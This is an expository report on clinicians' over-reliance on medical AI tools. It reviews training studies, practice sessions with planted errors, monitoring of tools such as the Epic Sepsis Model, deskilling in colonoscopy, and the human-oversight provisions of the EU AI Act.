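Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem able to distinguish helpful from harmful influence. That may well be true, but the ratings are indirect evidence for it, because a student who changed her ranking because of the chatbot should say that it influenced her, whether the change was good or bad. It would have been better to ask students whether they thought the new ranking was more accurate than the old one.

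The ratings suggest that the students were aware of being influenced. A teacher could use this awareness by telling them to recheck the evidence whenever they change an answer. Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, 26 (29%) became less accurate, so a second check would often have been worthwhile.

As with the doctors in Pakistan, every student received the training, so nobody can tell from the exercise whether the lecture kept the number who got worse down to 26 or made no difference. The students also worked on only one case, so the balance between improved and worsened answers may depend heavily on how well the chatbot handled it.

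Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion after such practice. The record of each student's two rankings would be useful in that discussion because it shows exactly where she abandoned a correct answer, whereas a lecture can only describe the tendency in general.

### Changing attitudes with a video

Many hospital briefings are much shorter than a course, with just a speaker or a video explaining that AI is powerful or that it makes mistakes. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested whether such a message changes how radiologists respond to AI advice.

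In the two experiments of their pilot, 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms and gave each breast a BI-RADS category. A button revealed an AI suggestion for each breast. The researchers had written the suggestions and made eight of the 30 wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Half of the errors were too high and half too low.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups before they started. Three groups watched a video of experts in medical AI describing its strengths, its pitfalls or both, and the fourth saw no video. This is closer to the missing trial than the courses are, because it compares briefed radiologists with unbriefed ones, and some of the advice they received during the task was wrong. But a short video about attitudes to AI teaches far less than a course on how to check its output.

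The other experiment varied the explanation given with the suggestion. One group could see only the suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a list of the features the suggestion was supposedly based on, such as the shape, margin and density of a lump.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe the effect of the videos and explanations as limited. Radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions whichever version they saw. This agrees with the chest X-ray experiment in which radiologists had a lower opinion of AI advice but still followed it. A video about pitfalls, like a disclaimer on every answer, doesn't help a radiologist identify the eight suggestions that are wrong.

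The pilot was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Its 92 radiologists were split into seven groups of about 13, and each group made roughly 100 decisions with a wrong suggestion available. A warning about pitfalls could have prevented a few errors in every hundred, and the researchers would not have been able to detect it.

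## Practice on cases where the tool is wrong

In error exposure training, a radiologist reads X-rays with her AI tool, including some on which it missed a collapsed lung, and then learns which ones it got wrong. Encountering these errors may make her check the tool's readings more often. Seeing a collapse she overlooked also teaches her where to look, which she can't learn from a briefing that only warns her that the tool sometimes misses one.

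Most of the direct evidence comes from outside medicine, from students running a simulated spacecraft.

### Students who were warned and students who met the errors

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repairs. Students could check the aid by clicking on gauges, which then stayed visible for ten seconds.

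All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were tiny (the percentages match 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Students who had experienced misses also checked more gauges while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

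When the aid missed another fault later in the test, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The warned students seem to have learned as much from a single miss during the test as the others had learned from the training. In a hospital, that first miss would involve a patient, and the radiologist might never hear about it.

The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. The aid's diagnoses had always been right in training. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the reverse design, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them look at the gauges more when there was no alarm. Training for the X-ray reader should therefore include both collapsed lungs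 that it missed and healthy lungs that it flagged.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave a similar task to 88 students, again after warning all of them. The aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half of them. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before | No earlier error | One earlier error |
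|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not seen the aid make an earlier error followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The benefit looks smaller after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, which would fit the lesson fading, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Trust ratings fell sharply after the early error and recovered slowly, but did not reach the level of students who had not yet seen the aid fail.

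Checking more often was not always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed to refute it, but four of those five seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. A radiologist can likewise look at a collapsed lung and dismiss it, so she needs practice interpreting what she checks.

The share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis varies widely, even between nearly identical experiments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives rates of 21% and 75% for two earlier studies with this kind of task. Comparing trained and untrained people is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

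### Teaching people about automation bias

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), a study of aircrews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested instruction that did not rely on practice errors. They compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Having a second person made no difference to either kind.

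One explanation is that wrong advice reminds people of their training, while a missing alarm does not. If so, instruction is least useful for the error the radiologist made with the unflagged film, and practice on cases the tool missed is the better remedy. The comparison is indirect, because the aircrew and spacecraft experiments used different tasks and no study tested the two kinds of training side by side.

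*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of studies from both traditions, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. But training can help without preventing every error. In several of these experiments it made one kind of error less common, though some trained people in all of them still made errors. Simple practice may also be the wrong kind, since practice with a tool that is nearly always right mostly teaches people to trust it.

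### Radiographers with an unreliable AI tool

The medical study closest to this kind of practice exposed people to many AI errors but never told them which of the AI's answers were wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (the "feedback" is the AI's output), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first decided without the AI's help, then saw a heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

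When the AI was wrong, its output lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's diagnosis, 33% of the time compared with 19% for the qualified radiographers.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 in both groups, to 3.4 among students and 3.2 among qualified radiographers. The researchers think this may mean that participants noticed the AI was fallible, but trusting a tool less in general is different from knowing which of its answers to reject. Sixteen people dropped out before the final rating, which could have shifted the averages.

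The study did not test training, since it had no untrained comparison group and no later test. But it recommends introducing new users to a tool with example cases that expose its weaknesses, and warns that manufacturers may not choose such cases for their demonstrations. A sales demonstration on ten films chosen because the tool reads them correctly would resemble the start of the mammography experiment described earlier, in which ten correct suggestions came before the errors.

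### A practice session, step by step

The session below combines features of the spacecraft training with others that are still only proposals. It uses the collapsed-lung reader.

1. The teacher chooses 50 of the hospital's past films whose true diagnosis is known. The reader was right on 40 and wrong on 10, with six missed collapses and four false flags. Its own past errors are better material than invented ones because they show how this product fails.
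2. She tells the learners that the set contains far more errors than they will meet at work and gives them the usual rate, but doesn't say which films are wrong.
3. The learner sees each film with the reader's result, accepts or rejects it, and states how confident she is, from 50% to 100%.
4. The correct answer appears, with any collapse outlined.
5. After the last film, the group discusses the errors that caught people out, what those films had in common, and which check would have exposed them.
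6. The teacher scores how many wrong results each learner accepted and how many right ones she rejected.
7. A few weeks later, the learners take a second test on new films.

The fourth step supplies what the radiographers never got, and what the trust-calibration exercise described earlier apparently lacked.

The confidence ratings help the teacher decide what to discuss. If a learner was 90% sure of 20 decisions and got only 14 right, she is overconfident on films like those. A mistake she made at 95% confidence also deserves more time than one at 55%, because at work she probably would not have asked a colleague about it.

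### When practice teaches blanket distrust

A radiologist who practices for half an hour with a tool that is wrong on one film in five could learn to distrust everything it produces. The table shows three invented results from the session and what each would mean at work if the reader is wrong on 5% of films.

| | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected | Errors caught per 1,000 films | Right results rejected per 1,000 films |
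|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 25 | 48 |
| Learned where the reader fails | 2 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Learned to distrust it | 2 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 40 | 285 |

The last two learners catch the same number of errors, but the distrustful one also overrules 285 correct results.

A learner can do this without being careless. Suppose that a faint line at the edge of the lung is five times as common on films the reader gets wrong as on those it gets right. When she sees one, the odds that the reader is wrong are

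practice set: (0.20 / 0.80) × 5 = 1.25, a chance of 56%

at work: (0.05 / 0.95) × 5 = 0.26, a chance of 21%

In the practice set, the clinician should overrule the AI tool. At work, the same line justifies a second look, especially because a missed collapse can kill, but overruling the tool every time would be wrong in about four out of five cases.

The radiography paper recommends training new users on a 30/70 split of correct and incorrect cases, which it calls a common benchmark. The numbers are presumably reversed, since a tool that is wrong 70% of the time would be useless. The paper cites earlier work for the benchmark, but its own experiment can't show which error rate teaches best because it used a single set of cases, in which 43% of the AI's answers were wrong. A lower error rate is more realistic but requires more films. At 5%, a learner has to read 200 films to see ten errors.

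A compromise would be to start with many errors, so that learners see the different kinds, and finish with a block of cases in which the tool errs at close to its normal rate. Marking learners down throughout for rejecting correct output gives them a reason not to reject everything.

The spacecraft experiments are somewhat reassuring. Students who had experienced missed alarms became more watchful when there was no alarm but checked the diagnoses no more than before, so their distrust was limited to the function that had failed. Reichenbach and colleagues found that an early error made students check more of the relevant readings (97% compared with 92%) without taking significantly longer. But opening a gauge takes a second, whereas properly rereading an X-ray takes minutes, so excessive checking would take much more time in a radiology department.

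### Reviewing notes that AI has drafted

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that correcting a visit note drafted by an AI scribe is a separate skill from writing one and that medical schools don't teach it. They looked at public information on 25 leading American schools and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes. They also report that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in these notes.

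Their proposed exercise follows the same pattern as the X-ray session. A trainee interviews an actor playing a patient while the scribe records. She then receives a draft into which the teacher has planted errors, corrects it, and rates how well she thinks she did before learning how many she caught. The first drafts contain one obvious kind of error, and later ones mix subtler kinds. A draft might include:

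- an omission, such as leaving out that the patient takes a blood thinner
- an invention, such as a normal heart examination that never took place
- a misattribution, such as recording the father's heart attack as the patient's own

Raka and colleagues note that omissions are the most common error in AI-drafted notes. They are probably also the hardest to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The spacecraft results suggest that practice on invented facts won't help much with missing ones, so omissions need their own exercises. Before opening the draft, a trainee could also list the four or five points the note must contain, then check the draft for each one.

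The teacher should count needless edits too. A trainee who deletes true statements or rewrites every sentence in her own style has not reviewed the draft well, even if she removes every planted error.

A harder exercise uses a draft with no factual errors but the wrong emphasis. The draft might list a patient's chest pain after his sore knee and his request for a repeat prescription. The trainee has to reorder the note and explain why. Raka and colleagues would leave this exercise until trainees have clinical experience, because someone who doesn't yet know what matters can't see that the emphasis is wrong.

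In intensive care, one team hands patients over to the next. *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care* (Teng, Tsuei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a drill for a whole team. The team receives an AI-written summary of a patient, traces the main claims back to the original data, looks for what is missing, and decides what would make it stop and call for help. In the paper's example, a dangerous summary reads well but omits that the patient needs increasing doses of a drug to maintain his blood pressure.

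Careful review uses some of the time that scribes save. Raka and colleagues cite an evaluation in which resident doctors with a scribe saved 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time. If a resident sees 16 patients and spends two extra minutes checking each note, she uses up 32 of those minutes, about a third.

### Other proposals from 2026

Several other papers from 2026 recommend simulating AI failures. Like the two exercises just described, these are proposals, and none of the papers reports a trial.

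In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) call for simulated emergencies in which an AI system joins the team and sometimes gives bad advice. The team would practise overruling it and then discuss how they had responded. Shaikh and Eppich stress that the simulated AI should communicate and fail as real systems do, rather than being unusually cooperative. Realism matters for any planted error, because learners who practise on invented, glaring mistakes, such as a tenfold overdose, may get better at spotting those but not the subtle ones their own software makes.

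Hayes (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, proposes fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors into images or into the settings of an automated system. In his example, a CT scanner sets its own parameters, and the radiographer notices that the patient's kidneys work poorly and reduces the dose of contrast dye. In a simulation, the system could leave the dose too high, and the student would have to notice the error, correct it and record the reason. Hayes is the founder and chief executive of Virtual Medical Coaching, so he may have a commercial interest in this kind of training. He acknowledges that the effect of fault injection on uncritical acceptance of AI output still needs direct study.

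Ong and colleagues base their proposal on aviation, where European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. They suggest scenarios in which the AI fails, as well as unannounced breaks during which clinicians have to work without it. A break tests whether a doctor can manage unaided, which depends mainly on whether she has kept her skills. It doesn't give her practice in recognising wrong output, because there is no output to judge. On a real ward, a break could also deprive a patient of useful help, so it is safer to hold one in a simulator or in a department with a second reader.

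### From the practice room to the ward

The spacecraft experiments tested participants on the same day they encountered errors in training. A radiologist may go weeks between serious misses by her AI reader and see hundreds of correct results in that time. If trust recovers over ten correct diagnoses, as it partly did in Reichenbach's experiment, one practice session a year may not be enough.

Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow trainees from the simulator into clinical work. They also point out that the standard scales for rating teamwork in simulations were designed for human teams and don't measure whether a clinician was right to overrule an AI system.

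Such studies would have to be very large if they relied on naturally occurring errors. Suppose untrained radiologists accept 50% of the reader's misses and trained ones accept 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 170 misses in each group. At the rates used earlier, the reader misses one collapsed lung per 1,000 films, so the study would need about 340,000 films. It would need still more because each radiologist reads many of them.

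A hospital could get an answer sooner by slipping old films with known AI errors into the ordinary queue. This would test radiologists under their normal workload. They should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which films are part of one. The system would have to keep the test reports out of patients' records, and reading the extra films would take time away from real cases.

After a software update, the reader may find the small collapses it used to miss but make mistakes on another kind of film. Staff who trained on the old errors would then look hardest in the wrong places. Before the update goes live, the hospital can run the new version on its archive of films with known diagnoses and build a new practice set from the mistakes.

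## Detecting misuse, skill loss and tool failure in use

A hospital can train staff only on the errors it knows about, and the clinicians who use a tool are badly placed to find them. A radiologist who accepts an AI reading that missed a collapsed lung does not know that she has done so. Suppose a new scanner raises the AI's misses from one film in 1,000 to two. If she reads 500 films a month, the misses on her films rise from one every two months to one a month, and she hears of one only if the patient comes back and somebody tells her. A department that reads 10,000 films a month goes from 10 misses to 20, an increase it can detect if it counts them.

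### The sepsis alert that missed two cases in three

The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic released in 2018 as part of its electronic patient record. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone independent had evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

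In 1,000 such hospitalisations, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would raise alerts for 23 of them, miss the other 47, and raise alerts for about 158 patients without sepsis. Sánchez points out that clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how the model performs across a population.

When the software misses a case of sepsis, doctors get no sign of the error. A doctor who recognises sepsis herself has no reason to check whether the software flagged it. False alerts are also hard to identify, because a patient who gets antibiotics after an alert and never develops sepsis may have been in no danger or may have been treated just in time.

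Even a doctor who counted false alerts would learn little, because a decent model for an uncommon disease also produces many. When researchers set the model's successor to catch 60% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, 13% of its alerts were correct. To doctors, it would have seemed about as unreliable as a model that caught 33% of cases.

The original model also counted antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis, so it could give a patient a high score because a doctor already suspected an infection. The doctor might well have taken the alert as confirmation of that suspicion.

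Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 findings, arguing that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold also catches fewer cases, so it would not have reduced the number of cases missed. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered a definition based on billing codes too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

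Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools were less accurate in outside studies than in the company's own.

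A tool can also fail one group of patients in a way that a doctor could not see from a single patient's score. Sánchez describes a 2019 audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that picked patients for extra care. The software used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. It selected too few Black patients because less had been spent on them than on other patients who were equally ill. In a simulation that predicted illness directly, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

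### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared it with the original on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's.

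In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the first outside test found that it performed poorly.

Hospitals still need to check the improved model locally. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught far fewer cases using Emory's threshold. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score, and the accuracy figures exclude them.

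Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version, with its output hidden from staff, on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They recalculated its accuracy every week for almost six months and found no drift. But the AUC for the same scores was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changes its definition between two checks could therefore see an improvement or a decline that the software did not cause.

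The overall figure also overstated the model's performance. In two-thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Alerts are most useful before staff order a lactate test, an early sign that they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores produced before that order, the AUC was also 0.75.

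Accuracy is harder to measure once staff can see the alerts. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, along with signs of organ failure. A doctor who orders a culture and antibiotics in response to a false alert can therefore help make it count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live. A silent test, which hides the alerts from staff, avoids the problem, but the four health systems already depended on the old alerts and could not switch them off to run one.

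### Agreement and override rates

Accuracy checks show whether the tool is failing, but not whether clinicians are catching its errors. The easiest measure of the latter is how often clinicians agree with the tool, which the software can count automatically. Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring agreement for signs of overreliance. The table shows why the agreement rate is hard to interpret, using an invented tool that is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases.

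| Clinician | Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Catches half the errors | 25 | 0 | 97.5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches half and overrules 25 right outputs | 25 | 25 | 95% |

The rate differs by five percentage points between perfect checking and no checking. The first and last clinicians have the same rate, though one lets through 25 errors and the other lets through none.

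Collecting more data solves only part of the problem. About 500 cases are enough to distinguish a 97.5% agreement rate from a 95% one. But a clinician who catches every error would also agree with the tool 97.5% of the time if it happened to be wrong on 2.5% of her cases, and hospitals rarely know the error rate that precisely.

Sánchez notes that a very low override rate can have other innocent reasons, such as simple cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may reflect alert fatigue rather than careful checking. He therefore advises against using override rates alone to judge performance. Setting a target for more overrides is dangerous because staff can meet it by rejecting good advice.

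A sudden change in how often a clinician agrees with the software is more informative than the level of agreement. If a radiologist's agreement rises from 95% to 99.5% within a few months while her colleagues' stays the same, and neither the software nor her mix of patients has changed, somebody should review her cases. It also helps to have clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, as Sánchez proposes, with a reason other than that the software made it. However, clinicians can start giving required reasons without thinking, as with the prescribing alerts described earlier.

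### Expert review and planted cases

When a clinician and an AI tool disagree, expert review can settle which was right. Without the expert review at Penda Health, the clinicians' rejection of red alerts might have been mistaken for healthy scepticism.

Over-reliance is found among the cases in which clinician and tool agreed, but hospitals tend to review the cases in which they disagreed. In the table, the clinician who catches half the tool's errors agrees with it 975 times, and 25 of those answers are wrong. Experts who reviewed a random 200 of the 975 would expect to find about five wrong answers. If they found five, the true share of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, so they could not tell whether she was catching most of the tool's errors or almost none.

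Random review usually misses rarer errors. At the rates used for the collapsed-lung reader, radiologists accept one miss in 2,000 films, so a random sample of 200 would contain no accepted misses nine times out of ten. The hospital could instead review the films of patients who had a chest CT or returned within a week. This finds more misses per hour of work, but it doesn't give a reliable miss rate, because some patients go to another hospital or never come back.

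The reviewers should judge each film before they see the AI's result. One reviewer is often not enough, as the disagreements on the Penda panel showed.

Planted test cases, like the old films described earlier, measure over-reliance directly because the hospital already knows the answer. If a radiologist accepts 10 of 20 planted errors, her true acceptance rate could be from about 27% to 73%. If ten radiologists together accept 100 of 200, the range for the group is roughly 43% to 57%. The method is much better for assessing a department than for ranking its members. The set also needs films that the AI read correctly, as in a practice session.

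Planting misses to test radiologists can change how alert they are. AHRQ warns that people become less vigilant when a tool rarely errs. If the tool misses one collapsed lung per 1,000 films and the hospital plants another miss in every 200, radiologists encounter six times as many misses as before. This may well keep them alert, which is good for patients, but the test results would then overstate how alert they are without the tests.

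Planting test cases works best for images. A hospital cannot put a fictitious septic patient on a ward, and an error planted in a drafted visit note is safe only if the system stops the note from reaching the patient's record.

Regular testing of clinicians has a precedent. Ong and colleagues note that Britain's diabetic retinopathy screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its photographs, though most doctors have no similar tests after their specialty exams.

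### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports cost little and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a screen that cuts off the end of a warning. But someone has to notice an error to report it. If a clinician catches 25 of a tool's 50 errors, she can report only those 25. The errors she accepts reach patients, and they are reported only if the harm comes to light later and someone connects it to the software. An absence of reports could mean that the tool is safe or that no one is checking it.

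Reporting systems also usually do not record how many times a tool was used, so the number of reports cannot be converted into a rate. Ten reports about a tool used 1,000 times are more worrying than ten about a tool used 100,000 times.

An investigator also needs to know what the clinician saw, which nobody could establish after the infant's death at Penda. A hospital can avoid this gap in the evidence by logging the software version, the output, the time it appeared and the clinician's response.

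A single report is most useful as a reason to search for similar errors. Suppose a nurse reports a collapsed lung that the AI reader missed on an X-ray taken with the patient lying down. The hospital can pull every such X-ray since the last software update and have radiologists reread them. If the AI reader missed 2 of 40 collapsed lungs, the reported miss may have been bad luck, but if it missed 15 of 40, the hospital should stop using it on these X-rays.

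### When the human fallback weakens

When a tool withholds an answer or breaks down, someone must be able to do the work without it. Deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after regular work with a tool, makes people less able to do this, and it may go unnoticed while the tool is working.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of skill loss at four Polish clinics. Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the endoscopists still did some examinations without it.

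The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI's introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The rate fell at all four clinics, and the association with AI remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

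The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change. The harm to patients may therefore be smaller than the headline figure suggests, although the study was too small to settle this.

### Objections to the before-and-after design

Factors other than AI may also have changed between the two periods, and the clinics' workload certainly did. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could explain the fall. Endoscopists in a hurry may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but the researchers had no data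 on withdrawal times.

The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge both the change in caseload and this possibility.

The results with AI add to the doubt, because endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their unaided rate before it arrived. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists were busier, detection would have fallen with and without AI, as it did. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because regular exposure to it has made the endoscopists in the comparison groups worse. The study cannot show which explanation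 is right.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the clinicians may have kept their skill but searched less systematically, because they were used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Someone with decades of experience seems unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which a clinician practises less what the tool does reliably and attends more to other parts of the task. They consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The distinction affects the remedy, because a reminder might be enough to correct a lapse of attention, whereas a lost skill needs practice.

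In their published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. One prospective trial has followed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* measured how often endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, the indicator Norway's national registry uses. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that endoscopists' skills neither improved nor declined in a prospective trial, apparently this one. That result weakens the case for deskilling but does not rule it out, because an indicator that ignores polyps under 5 mm could miss a decline in finding small adenomas.

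A real loss would not by itself be a reason to give up the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If it adds 8.1 points when it is on and costs 6.0 when it is off, overall detection improves as long as it is on for more than

6.0 / (6.0 + 8.1) = 43%

of examinations. The true break-even point is higher if those trials exaggerate the benefit. On these figures, the worst arrangement is to use AI often enough to lose the skill but leave many patients without it, for example because a clinic has one AI system for three rooms.

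### Minimum unaided practice

Airlines faced this problem decades ago. Ong and colleagues write that a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who followed the coloured route on their displays and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. Ong and colleagues conclude that the decline is predictable and can be reversed if somebody acts on it. Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. Pilots also record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at intervals and compare them with the flight plan, which keeps them involved while the autopilot flies.

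Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and that the results serve as a baseline for both the clinician and the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in ordinary work or simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without it. No trial has shown that either proposal preserves skill, or how much unaided practice is enough.

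Unaided practice can harm patients. If AI really raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, a clinic that switches it off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies will miss adenomas in about eight patients in whom the AI would have helped find them. With X-rays, radiologists can practise without depriving patients of the AI's help by making their own decision before seeing its output. The hospital can also use those decisions to measure their unaided performance. Colonoscopy software could perhaps withhold its marks until the endoscopist has finished a section of bowel, although she might then have to go back over it.

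Clinicians can sensibly practise without AI on easy patients during a quiet afternoon, but the results would overstate their unaided skill. To measure that skill, the hospital should choose unaided cases at random or by date, as the Polish clinics did, and start before clinicians begin using the tool. A later comparison of examinations with and without AI shows how much the AI helps at that point, but any decline in unaided skill will make the AI look more useful.

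A clinic needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. An endoscopist who does 300 colonoscopies a year, a tenth of them unaided, would take 27 years to do that many. A group of 19 such endoscopists would take less than a year and a half. A hospital could better assess individuals with a standard set of recorded examinations with known adenomas, though this would not test how well they handle the camera.

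Trainees have no earlier skill to compare with. Ong and colleagues call the risk to them "never-skilling", and suggest that hospitals might restrict access to AI until a trainee has basic competence. The Polish study included only experienced endoscopists, so it provides no evidence about beginners. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who learn with AI will look for the AI's marks instead of polyps. They recommend regular sessions without AI, formal assessments, and teaching on serrated polyps, a flatter kind that AI may not help endoscopists find.

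## What laws and regulators require

The law rarely requires measures as specific as scheduling sessions without AI or adding old films to the queue to test radiologists, so hospitals that do these things do them by choice. Instead, the law divides responsibility among the company that makes a tool, the hospital that installs it and the clinician who acts on its output. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each divide it differently.

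### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act calls the maker the provider, and the hospital or doctor running her own practice the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software, including the collapsed-lung reader.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act puts risk measures in much the same order as ISO 14971 and requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so it can't ignore the likelihood that busy radiologists will only glance at films the AI hasn't flagged.

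Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
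- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

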